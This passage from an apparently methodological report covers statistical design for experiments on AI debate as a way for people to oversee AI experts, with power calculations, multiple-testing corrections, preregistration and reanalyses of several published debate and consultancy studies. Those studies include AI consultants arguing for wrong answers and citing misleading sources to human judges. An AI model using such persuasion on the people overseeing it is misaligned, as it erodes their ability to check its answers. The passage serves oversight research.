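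Near 75 percent accuracy, a slope variance of 0.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points, the value assumed for judges in the tables above. But the estimate of 0.3 comes from so few consultancies per judge that the true value could be much larger or smaller. No published study estimates the slope variance for questions. Researchers can run the simulation with low, middle and high values and plan for one of the less favorable results.

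Running the same simulation with a true gap of zero is equally important. About 5 percent of the results should then be significant. If 12 percent are, the analysis is too lenient for so few clusters, and part of its apparent power comes from a raised rate of false positives. With 1,000 repetitions, the estimated power is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

### Reader studies in radiology

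Radiologists face the same design problem when they compare two kinds of scan or test a computer aid. Experienced readers are scarce, while an archive may hold images from hundreds of patients. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, often 5 to 20 readers interpret every case with both methods. The usual outcome is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

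In the Obuchowski–Rockette method, one of the standard approaches, the variance of the difference between two methods with *R* readers is

$$Var = \frac{2}{R}\left[\sigma^2_{TR} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon} - Cov_1 + (R-1)(Cov_2 - Cov_3)\right].$$

Here σ²*TR* measures how much the readers differ in their response to the two methods, and σ²*ε* is the error variance due to the sample of cases and to a reader's inconsistency. The three covariances arise because everyone reads the same cases. *Cov*₁ is for one reader using two methods, *Cov*₂ for two readers using the same method, and *Cov*₃ for two readers using different methods. As *R* grows, the variance approaches 2(*Cov*₂ − *Cov*₃), which only more cases can reduce. A debate study with a fixed set of questions has the same limit.

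Planners take these quantities from a pilot or an earlier study, choose a number of readers they can recruit, and calculate how many cases they need. Debate researchers could do the same if studies reported how much the gap varied between judges and between questions, or released the individual verdicts labeled by judge, question and expert.

Debate studies could also borrow the idea of suspicion scores. Debate judges usually state a probability, which the accuracy figure ignores. An outcome based on these probabilities would often need fewer verdicts, but it would measure something slightly different, because a protocol could improve the probabilities without changing judges' answers.

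Some radiology studies also use a split-plot design, in which separate groups of readers interpret separate sets of cases. This covers more cases for the same amount of reading, like the row above with 240 questions. The fully crossed design suits debate studies less well, because each reader sees the same case twice. Radiologists typically wait several weeks between readings so that they forget the case among hundreds of others, but a debate judge who has spent ten minutes on a story's plot is more likely to remember the answer.

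### What a study would cost

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts, which took at least nine minutes each on average. At ten minutes and their rate of $35 an hour, a verdict costs about $5.80. If practice takes as long as real judging, training adds a fixed cost of about $400 for each judge who stays, with 48 practice questions per recruit and 21 of 30 recruits kept.

With costs like these, the cheapest design uses about 65 verdicts per judge, if there are enough questions. The table gives approximate sample sizes for 80 percent power under the same assumptions.

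| True gap | Questions | Judges | Verdicts per judge | Judges' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 | 49 | 50 | $34,000 |
| 10 points | 100 | 23 | 65 | $18,000 |
| 10 points | 200 | 19 | 65 | $15,000 |
| 5 points | 100 | Impossible | – | – |
| 5 points | 200 | 163 | 65 | $127,000 |
| 5 points | 400 | 89 | 65 | $69,000 |

The rows with about 20 judges need one or two more judges to allow for the *t* distribution. The totals exclude the cost of running the AI experts, building the software and managing the judges.

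It is worth spending a lot to prepare more questions. Going from 50 to 100 questions saves about $16,000 in judges' pay for a 10-point gap, and going from 200 to 400 saves $58,000 for a 5-point gap. But a study of a 5-point gap would probably need a new source of questions, since Khan and colleagues had only 200.

Untrained participants are much cheaper. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. Suppose that sessions last 15 minutes, accuracies are 58 and 48 percent, and there are 100 questions with the same variation as before. A study with one verdict per person would need to recruit about 1,540 people to get about 1,130 usable participants, and would cost roughly £5,500. It would show whether debate helps members of the public. An AI developer that plans to employ specialist overseers needs to know whether debate helps selected and trained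 judges, which the more expensive design would show.

### Language models as extra judges

A language model is cheap and can judge the same question under both protocols without remembering the first session, so the one-story rule is unnecessary. Khan and colleagues used 400 questions in one experiment with model judges and 47 in their final human test. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Researchers may therefore want to gain power by replacing most of the human judges with models.

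A panel of models provides less information than the same number of independent judges, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent, or effective, votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, 21 combinations of model and prompt gave about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt for the same model added less than a different model.

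People also share mistakes. Kohli estimated that groups of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for models. Dooskin (2026) found no such advantage for people in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from a company that sells AI predictions of website tests. Fifteen human experts who predicted which of two page designs would win were worth about 1.8 independent votes, and a panel of 16 model votes was worth about 2. Shared professional beliefs could explain why the experts agreed with one another but did no better than chance.

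These correlations measure errors under a single protocol, whereas a debate study compares two. A question that is hard for every model under both protocols raises the error correlation, but its difficulty cancels out when one protocol's accuracy is subtracted from the other's. A debate study therefore needs the correlation between models' accuracy gaps on the same question, which none of these studies reports. Several models may provide more information about the gap than one would expect from their effective votes.

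The more serious objection is that models may respond to debate differently from people. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate beat consultancy by about 22 points with model judges (76 against 54 percent) and by 10 with human judges. Letting the judge question the debaters lowered the models' accuracy and left human accuracy unchanged. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, not quite a significant change, and GPT-5.2's rose from 85 to 90. Part of the difference is that the models already knew many of the answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are also less used to judging debates than to answering questions directly, and recommend studies with human judges for comparison.

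More model verdicts cannot correct this kind of error. If the accuracy gap is 12 points larger for models than for people, a million model verdicts will give a very precise estimate that is about 12 points too high for people. A human study with a standard error of 5 points would usually come closer to the true gap for people.

Researchers can use model verdicts to adjust a human result. Suppose that models judge 400 questions, people judge 47 of them, and the models' and people's accuracy gaps correlate at 0.5 across questions. The models' results show whether the 47 questions were unusually favorable to debate, and the analysis can correct for part of that. With the values assumed for the study by Khan and colleagues, the standard error would fall only from 5.0 to about 4.8 points, because the correction does not reduce the variation between judges or the noise in single verdicts. Kohli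 cites a related proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that when a model judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

Model judges are more useful before the human study begins. They can help find ambiguous questions, tune the debaters' prompts and eliminate weak protocols, so that human judges spend their time on a few important comparisons. Their results can also suggest ways to make each human verdict cheaper. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave model judges nearly all the benefit of a debate, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If a small pilot with human judges confirmed this, researchers could shorten the sessions and collect more verdicts for the same money.

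## Testing many protocols and subgroups at once

The power calculations so far assumed that a study makes one comparison, but most debate studies make many. Carro and colleagues tested people under five conditions and then reanalyzed the answers under two voting rules. Rahman and colleagues report about 30 p-values for their human judges alone. Each extra test makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

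The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Suppose that no protocol makes any difference and that the *k* tests are independent. Each test has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing, so

$$FWER = 1 - 0.95^k.$$

When there are no true differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 23 percent for five independent tests, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for 20. Tests within one study usually share data, which lowers the chance somewhat. For example, five protocols form ten pairs, but each protocol appears in four of them, so with equal groups the chance is about 29 percent instead of 40.

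### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

Suppose researchers compare six debate formats with consultancy and get p-values of 0.003, 0.009, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.60. Without a correction, five of the six formats differ significantly from consultancy.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, which is six here. Only the smallest p-value stays below 0.05, at 0.003 × 6 = 0.018. The method works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false positive among the six tests cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

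Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many results.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by 6, the next by 5, the next by 4, and so on.
3. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.

The shrinking multiplier still keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5 percent. Suppose the protocol has no effect in four of the six tests. The smallest p-value among those four comes third at the latest, so its multiplier is at least 4. It therefore has to be below 0.05/4 to count as significant, and the chance that any of the four is that small is at most 5 percent.

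The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. A researcher who controls it at 5 percent accepts that a long list of discoveries will contain a few errors. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. Starting from the largest p-value and working back, it lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the one ranked after it. The procedure controls the false discovery rate for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones.

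| Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| 0.012 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Bonferroni leaves one significant result, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Holm is preferable to Bonferroni, except that Bonferroni is easier to build into a sample-size calculation. Controlling the false discovery rate, as Benjamini–Hochberg does, suits a screening stage, where researchers choose a few formats to test again and a wrong choice only means collecting some extra verdicts. Controlling the family-wise error rate, as Bonferroni and Holm do, is safer for the final claim that a protocol works.

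Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. With ten tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and an estimate must lie at least 2.81 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. To detect a gap between 84 and 74 percent with 80 percent power, a study would need about 435 independent verdicts per protocol instead of 256. Dropping a weak protocol before the main study often takes fewer verdicts than keeping it and correcting for the extra tests.

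### Partial pooling

Corrections change the p-values but leave the estimates alone, so the best-looking format still appears as good as it did before. A hierarchical model changes the estimates. It treats the formats as a sample from a population of similar formats, in the same way that a mixed-effects model treats judges, and pulls each result towards the average:

$$\text{adjusted} = \bar y + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\,(y_k - \bar y).$$

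Here *y*ₖ is the observed accuracy of format *k*, *ȳ* is the average over all formats, and τ² is the variance of their true accuracies. Noisy results move further toward *ȳ* than precise ones.

Suppose five debate formats score 84, 80, 78, 73 and 70 percent on 100 independent verdicts each. The average is 77 percent, and the standard error of each score is about 4.21 points. The variance of the five scores is 31, of which chance accounts for 4.21² ≈ 17.7, leaving 13.3 for τ². The fraction in the formula is 13.3/31 ≈ 0.43, and the adjusted accuracies are about 80, 78, 77, 75 and 74 percent.

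Partial pooling shrinks the estimated difference between the best and worst formats from 14 points to 6, with a 95 percent interval from about −2 to 14. A test on that pair alone would have given p = 0.02. Partial pooling makes large estimated differences between similar formats rarer and predicts more realistically how the top-scoring format would do if tested again, but it does not keep the family-wise error rate at a chosen level.

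The method assumes that nobody had reason to expect a particular format to do better. Consultancy therefore shouldn't be pooled with five kinds of debate, because the model would pull its estimate towards theirs. Five formats are also too few to estimate τ² precisely, and the estimate can easily be zero, as can the estimated variance between judges when there are few of them.

### What counts as one family

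Every correction for multiple testing depends on which tests the researchers group into a family. A workable rule is to group tests if a significant result in any one of them would lead to the same claim. If researchers would claim that debate works after a significant result for any of six formats, those six tests are a family. Tests on people and tests on language models can usually be separate families because they support different conclusions.

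A claim that requires all of several results to be significant needs no correction for multiple testing. For example, to claim that debate helps both mainstream and skeptical judges, researchers need a significant result for each group, and getting both by chance is less likely than getting just one.

Whether a published result is significant can depend on which comparisons are corrected together. Michael and colleagues found p = 0.04 for debate against consultancy with human experts, and no difference with GPT-4 as the expert. If both comparisons count as tests of the claim that debate beats consultancy, Holm's method raises 0.04 to 0.08. Khan and colleagues found p = 0.001 with static transcripts and 0.048 with interaction. Holm's method leaves the second value at 0.048, whereas the Bonferroni correction would raise it to 0.096.

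Carro and colleagues defined a separate family of tests for each research question about language-model judges. GPT-5.2's improvement after debate has an adjusted p-value of 0.044 in the family about how various proprietary models respond. Merging that family with the neighboring one, about Claude Sonnet 4, would probably have raised the p-value above 0.05. Either grouping is defensible, so a result this close to the threshold is weak evidence.

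Using several outcome measures adds more tests, since the same sessions can yield final accuracy, the change in accuracy, confidence and calibration. *When does debate help a weak judge* shows how far two measures can differ in experiments with language-model judges. In one consultancy condition, the judge always agreed with the consultant. Its accuracy was 60.8 percent, but its macro-F1, the balanced score that Elasky and colleagues also used, was 0.378. The researchers chose macro-F1 for this reason, and when a reader objected that it depends on how many answers are right, they recalculated the results with another measure.

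Researchers can avoid most of this problem by naming one primary outcome and one primary comparison before they collect data. That test needs no correction, and they can present the rest as exploratory. Some statisticians object to corrections altogether because the choice of which tests to correct together is arbitrary. For example, a team would correct for five comparisons published in one paper but not for the same five published separately. The objection is fair, but it better supports reporting every comparison and pooling similar ones than treating the smallest of 30 p-values as if it were the only one.

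### Five conditions and 507 people

Carro and colleagues recruited paid participants through the research platform Prolific and asked them about ten developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built reliable ones. The researchers called those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size.

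The participant then chose between two specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert, the participant answered again.

Two of the five conditions were consultancy and ordinary debate. In a third, the final question was about a different subtopic, to see whether the effect of the debate carried over. In the other two, participants answered after a debate and then discussed the question in a chat room, either with other people or with two language models.

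The researchers used G*Power, a program for power calculations, to choose the sample size. They wanted to test for an interaction between protocol and prior belief, that is, whether the difference between grounded and erroneous judges varies by protocol. They calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 in each of the ten combinations of protocol and belief, to detect an effect of *f* = 0.25 with 80 percent power.

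An interaction of that size is very large. When accuracy is near 50 percent, it could mean that the difference between grounded and erroneous judges is the same under four protocols and about 62 points larger under the fifth. Even with 507 people, the corresponding figure is nearly 40 points. The calculation therefore gives little assurance about smaller differences between protocols.

The table gives the results for all judges, with the numbers who changed their answer calculated from the reported percentages. The groups add up to 493.

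| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
| Debate, different final question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | 1.0 |

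For most of these comparisons, Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the judges whose verdicts changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In ordinary debate, 23 judges changed, 19 of them from wrong to right. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0026.

Holm's method raised that p-value from about 0.003 to 0.028, roughly an elevenfold increase. The results for all judges contain 11 before-and-after comparisons of accuracy, counting the two voting rules and the stages of discussion, so an increase of about that size is expected. The debate result remains statistically significant after this fairly strict correction.

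The same correction had a larger effect on the subgroup results. Among the 45 erroneous judges in ordinary debate, 13 changed to the right answer and two to the wrong one, for a raw p-value of 0.007. Splitting every comparison by belief doubles the number of tests, and the p-value after correction is 0.163. Carro and colleagues therefore treat the larger gains of erroneous judges as descriptive. They also note that people who start with more wrong answers have more room to improve.

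McNemar's test still treats the 92 judges as independent, although they share ten topics. For single language-model judges, the researchers found intraclass correlations within topics of no more than 0.04. If the changes in people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.04, the design effect with about nine judges per topic would be 1.3. The raw p-value would rise to about 0.009, and the adjusted p-value would no longer be below 0.05.

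Carro and colleagues did allow for clustering in two places. For the discussions between people, they computed the net change in correct answers in each room and ran a sign-flip test on the rooms. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. For debates with a different final question, they resampled whole topics and got a 95 percent interval for accuracy of 49 to 67 percent. This is slightly narrower than the interval for 89 independent verdicts, which is about 48 to 69 percent. Ten topics are too few for this kind of bootstrap to be reliable.

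### Debate against consultancy in the same experiment

The researchers summarize their first finding as "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not." Each half describes a change within one condition, so neither is a test of whether debate did better than consultancy. A significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other don't establish a difference between them, as Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained in a 2006 paper. The non-significant effect may be nearly as large as the significant one, or so uncertain that it could be larger.

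Carro and colleagues planned two other tests to compare protocols directly, one on final answers and one on changes. In their main results and the extended results for human judges, the only single-judge protocols they compare this way are the two kinds of debate. The published counts are enough to compare debate with consultancy too.

Final accuracy was 57.6 percent in debate and 48.8 percent in consultancy. This 9-point gap is not statistically significant (95 percent interval about −6 to 24 points, p about 0.24). Accuracy rose by 16.3 points in debate and fell by 2.5 in consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points with a p-value between 0.03 and 0.04. That difference would also be non-significant after any correction for even two tests.

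The two analyses give different results because the debate group started 10 points lower. The researchers ran the conditions as separate experiments, so the lower start may reflect chance differences in their participants or questions. Comparing changes adds the full 10 points to debate's estimated advantage, while comparing final answers makes no adjustment for the lower start. A regression that adjusts final accuracy for the initial answer gives an estimate between the two, a gap of about 12 points (p ≈ 0.08).

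The same study has more data on debate, because participants in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered the question again before they talked to anyone. Up to that point, their procedure was the same as in ordinary debate. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one condition and 3.8 in the other. When these two groups are combined with the ordinary debate group, 58 of the 324 judges changed to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, with a p-value of about 0.0004 if the judges are independent.

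Pooling gives much stronger evidence that debate raises accuracy, but it lowers the estimated gain from 16 points to 10. It also nearly removes the difference in starting accuracy between debate and consultancy. After pooling, debate's advantage over consultancy is about 10 points in final accuracy and 13 points in the change in accuracy, with p-values of about 0.1 for both. Most of the uncertainty now comes from consultancy, which only 80 people judged.

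The reverse mistake is to read a non-significant difference as equality. Final accuracy was nearly the same whether the last question concerned the debate's subtopic or a different one, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit transfers. But their interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, which is wide enough to include losing the entire benefit. Accuracy when the last question concerned a different subtopic was also not significantly above chance.

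The highest accuracy in the human experiments came from voting. A majority vote in groups of three was right 62.5 percent of the time after debate, up from 43.1, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.8. Both increases have an adjusted p-value of 0.028. The researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate in the ordinary and discussion conditions, and the groups never met. The three significant results for accuracy therefore come from overlapping sets of judges and do not confirm one another.

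The two voting rules differ by only two groups out of 72, far too few to rank them. The choice of group members also mattered. The 216 judges who ended up in groups improved by 13.0 points individually, compared with 4.6 points for the other 108 judges in those conditions. That difference could be due to chance, but it means a different grouping might have produced a smaller gain.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges

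To vary the judges' beliefs, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the experts and could cite both factual and misleading web sources. The judges could ask questions in each round.

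| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Final accuracy gap | p-value if verdicts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points | 0.001 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points | 0.0006 |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points | 0.30 |

The p-values in the table come from a simple test of two proportions. Rahman and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the first two gaps and p = 0.2 for the third, but do not name the test. A figure caption also gives p < 0.01 for the skeptics, but that is hard to reconcile with 437 verdicts and a gap of under 5 points.

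The report's headline tests probably ignore clustering. In a related result, mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies, and the report gives a *z* statistic of −4.21 for the difference. A two-proportion test that treats all 459 of those sessions as independent gives the same value.

Multiple testing matters less for the overall gap. Even if the gap were one of 30 tests in a single family, its Holm-adjusted p-value would be just below 0.05. Clustering matters more, but the gap probably remains significant after accounting for it. Suppose, as assumed earlier for Khan and colleagues, that the gap varies with a standard deviation of 10 points across judges and 20 points across claims. With roughly 51 judges who saw both protocols and 121 claims, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 3.9 points. The interval then runs from about 2 to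 18 points, with a p-value of about 0.01.

The difference between the belief groups is much less certain. Rahman and colleagues say that debate helps mainstream judges most, and the two gaps do look different, at 15.2 and 4.7 points. Their standard errors are 4.4 and 4.5 points, so the difference between them is

$$15.2 - 4.7 = 10.5, \qquad SE = \sqrt{4.4^2 + 4.5^2} \approx 6.3.$$

Even before adjusting for clustering, the 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to 23 points and the p-value is about 0.10, so the data are compatible with debate helping both groups equally.

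The researchers' own model leads to the same conclusion. They fitted three mixed-effects logistic regressions, one for each protocol and one for both together, with a random intercept for each judge. The combined model includes an interaction between belief and protocol, which is the right way to test whether debate helps one group more. The interaction's odds ratio is 1.55 (interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13), meaning that debate multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by a factor 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for skeptics.

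That model has no random slopes and no term for claims, each of which received about seven verdicts. Adding these terms would probably widen the interval. The odds ratios for belief in the consultancy and debate models are also not directly comparable, because the consultancy model adjusts for judges' political stance and the debate model adjusts for their type of residence. The researchers chose the debate model's adjustment variables partly by stepwise selection.

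The order of the sessions is a problem for every row of the table. All 68 judges completed consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debate phase, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Both this selection and the judges' earlier practice would tend to raise debate's score.

Initial accuracy, measured before the AI experts spoke, was only 1.8 points higher in the debate sessions. The selected judges evidently knew little more about COVID-19 than the full group, but they may have been better at questioning an AI system, which initial accuracy does not measure. Calculating the consultancy figure from the same 51 people would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

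The abstract of the conference version adds climate change as a second subject and gives debate's advantage for human judges as 4 to 10 percent across the two. Whether debate works better on one subject than the other is another subgroup comparison and needs its own test.

Testing whether a gap differs between two subgroups requires a large sample. When the subgroups are equal in size, the difference between their gaps has about twice the standard error of the overall gap. A study like Rahman and colleagues' would need about 2,500 independent verdicts, nearly three times as many as they collected, to have 80 percent power to detect a true difference of 10.5 points between the gaps for mainstream and skeptical judges.

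## Preregistration, pilots and when to stop collecting data

Holm's method and similar corrections adjust for the tests that researchers ran, but not for those they would have run if the verdicts had come out differently. A team can report a single comparison of debate with consultancy and still have a false-positive rate well above 5 percent if it chose the exclusions, outcome, statistical model or stopping point after seeing the data.

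### Choices made after seeing the verdicts

Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good, and a fifth of the verdicts come from judges who read the transcripts suspiciously fast. The researchers have no rule for whether to exclude these judges, so they look at the accuracies with and without them and test only the version with the clearer gap. That test gives a false positive about 7 percent of the time. If they also choose between two outcomes that correlate at 0.5, such as final accuracy and the change in accuracy, the rate rises to roughly 13 percent.

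This can happen even if everyone on the team is honest and tries only one version. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem arises even when researchers perform only one analysis, if its details depend on the data. Collins explains in *P-hacking and the garden of forking paths* that researchers who had seen different data might have run a different analysis. If the fast readers had happened to favor debate, they might have looked like efficient judges, and the team would have kept them for reasons that seemed just as good.

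Michael Wiebe, an economics student whose letter appears in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), asked whether the problem of forking paths was simply multiple testing. The arithmetic is the same, but a correction requires the number of tests, which nobody knows here, not even the researchers. Gelman (2014), in *questions about too good to be true*, made this criticism of a study about colors. The researchers had been free to choose which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colors to study, whether or not they had gone looking for a result.

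### Looking at the results early

When to stop collecting data is another such choice. Suppose two protocols both have a true accuracy of 80 percent. Researchers plan to collect up to 250 independent verdicts per protocol, test the gap in accuracy after every 50, and stop as soon as p is below 0.05. The third column below gives the probability that they have declared a false positive by each look.

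| Verdicts per protocol | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | False positives so far | Pocock threshold for p | O'Brien–Fleming threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.7 points | 5.0% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 11.1 points | 8.3% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 150 | 9.1 points | 10.7% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 7.8 points | 12.6% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 250 | 7.0 points | 14.2% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

With each look at the data, the gap may cross the significance threshold by chance, and researchers who stop when it does never collect the later verdicts that would have brought it back down. Ten looks raise the false-positive rate to 19 percent, and twenty raise it to 25 percent. Early false positives are also large, since a team that stops at the first look will report a gap of at least 16 points.

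Sequential designs allow interim looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. The last two columns show two common sets of thresholds that keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it very hard to stop early, and its final threshold is almost the same as in a design with no interim looks.

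For true accuracies of 84 and 74 percent, a study with a single test needs 256 independent verdicts per protocol for 80 percent power. With five looks at the data, a study using the O'Brien–Fleming rule needs at most about 263 verdicts per protocol and stops on average at about 210. With Pocock's rule, it needs up to 315 and stops on average at about 205. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is therefore the better choice for most debate studies, because its average is nearly as low and it adds only about 7 verdicts per protocol if the study runs to the end.

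Both rules assume that each batch of verdicts adds the same amount of new information. This assumption fails if the same 20 judges keep answering questions, because extra verdicts do not reduce the variation between judges. Researchers can avoid this by giving each batch its own judges and its own questions. Small batches are also a problem, because a sign-flip test on judges' gaps needs at least 19 judges to produce a p-value below 0.000005, even if every gap has the same sign. One interim look halfway through is usually enough for a study of this size.

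Researchers can check dropout rates or broken software as often as they like, provided that they do not look at accuracy by protocol.

### What to fix in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated record of their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they see the data. Mellor, Corker and Whaley's *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox* names two of the problems that motivate this practice, switching outcomes and leaving results unreported. Researchers can still change their plans after registering them, but readers can see what they changed.

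A general preregistration template would not cover some of the choices in a debate study. The entries below are for a hypothetical study with about 78 percent power to detect a 10-point gap, given the variation among judges and among questions assumed earlier.

| Decision | An entry exact enough to be useful |
|---|---|
| Judge screening | Exclude anyone who misses either of two named attention questions, and recruit a replacement before scoring any verdicts |
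| Question set | 100 listed questions, one per story, which two readers have checked for ambiguity |
| Protocol wording | Full instructions and prompts, the debating model and its version, three rounds of fixed length |
| Primary comparison | Share of correct final verdicts in debate minus the share in consultancy, with the consultant right half the time |
| Clustering method | Mixed-effects model with random slopes for judges and questions; if it does not converge, remove the correlations first |
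| Sample size | 40 judges with 24 verdicts each, half under each protocol |
| Stopping rule | One look after 20 judges and 50 questions, stopping if p < 0.005; otherwise a final test at p < 0.048 |

The simulated verdicts from the power calculation will show beforehand how often the planned model needs its fallback.

### The experiment by Recchia and colleagues

Recchia and colleagues registered their main experiment, so it is a useful model even though it tested AI-written research guidance rather than debate. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4 and then checked it online. Of the 48 answers, 36 were right, and the participants knew that most were. Half of the participants also received six AI-written suggestions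 of what to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses: that guidance would raise the number of correct answers, the final probability that participants gave to the correct answer, and the increase in that probability from start to finish. They measured the last two in log odds. The main test of each hypothesis was a *t*-test comparing the two groups, with one score per participant.

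None of the three differences was significant. Accuracy was 73 percent with guidance and 74 percent without (p = 0.19). The standard deviations of participants' scores were 6 and 4 points, so with 53 people in each group the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{6^2}{53} + \frac{4^2}{53}} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}.$$

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to 1 points. The power simulation had predicted 90 percent power to detect an improvement of about 8 points, but with a standard error of 1 point, the study actually had that much power for an improvement of about 3 points. This null result is therefore more informative than the non-significant gaps in small debate studies, because the interval rules out any sizeable average benefit from the guidance on these questions.

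The precision comes partly from how similar the participants' scores were. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored exactly 75 percent, and most people scored close to that. Ten others who answered the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

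The interval applies to new participants answering the same 48 questions. If the effect of guidance varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the value assumed earlier for debate, the interval for new questions of the same kind would run from about −7 to 5 points. Guidance could expose an AI error only on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Experts judged that 39 percent of the suggestions for those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better suggestions might have worked, but 12 questions is a small sample for testing that.

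### Two waves

Recchia and colleagues planned to recruit in two waves for logistical reasons, with 70 people in the first and 36 in the second. Dropouts changed the numbers to 67 and 39. The researchers also reported each wave separately as an exploratory analysis.

| Participants | Accuracy with guidance | Accuracy without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
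| Both waves (106) | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

If the researchers had stopped after the first wave, they would have reported that guidance makes people worse at checking AI answers. All three measures pointed in that direction, with p-values between 0.018 and 0.029. If they had planned a formal test at that point, they could have stopped and reported harm under Pocock's threshold of about 0.03. Under the O'Brien–Fleming threshold, which is about 0.01 with 63 percent of the sample collected, they would have had to continue.

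The waves also differed in design, because Recchia and colleagues decided during the study that their instructions and incentives were deficient. In the second wave, they offered $15 for each correct answer and let participants stop researching once they felt sure. These changes may explain why the apparent harm disappeared, but so could chance. The effect of guidance on accuracy differed between the waves by 3 or 4 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. Registering the sample size helped here, because the researchers had to base their verdict on all 106 people, whatever the first 67 showed.

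### One change, two p-values

The third hypothesis shows how much can depend on which analysis the researchers name as primary. Participants with guidance moved towards the correct answer by 1.00 in log odds, and those without by 1.17. The *t*-test on this difference gave p = 0.09. The registered secondary analysis, a mixed-effects model, estimated nearly the same difference, −0.16, and gave p = 0.010.

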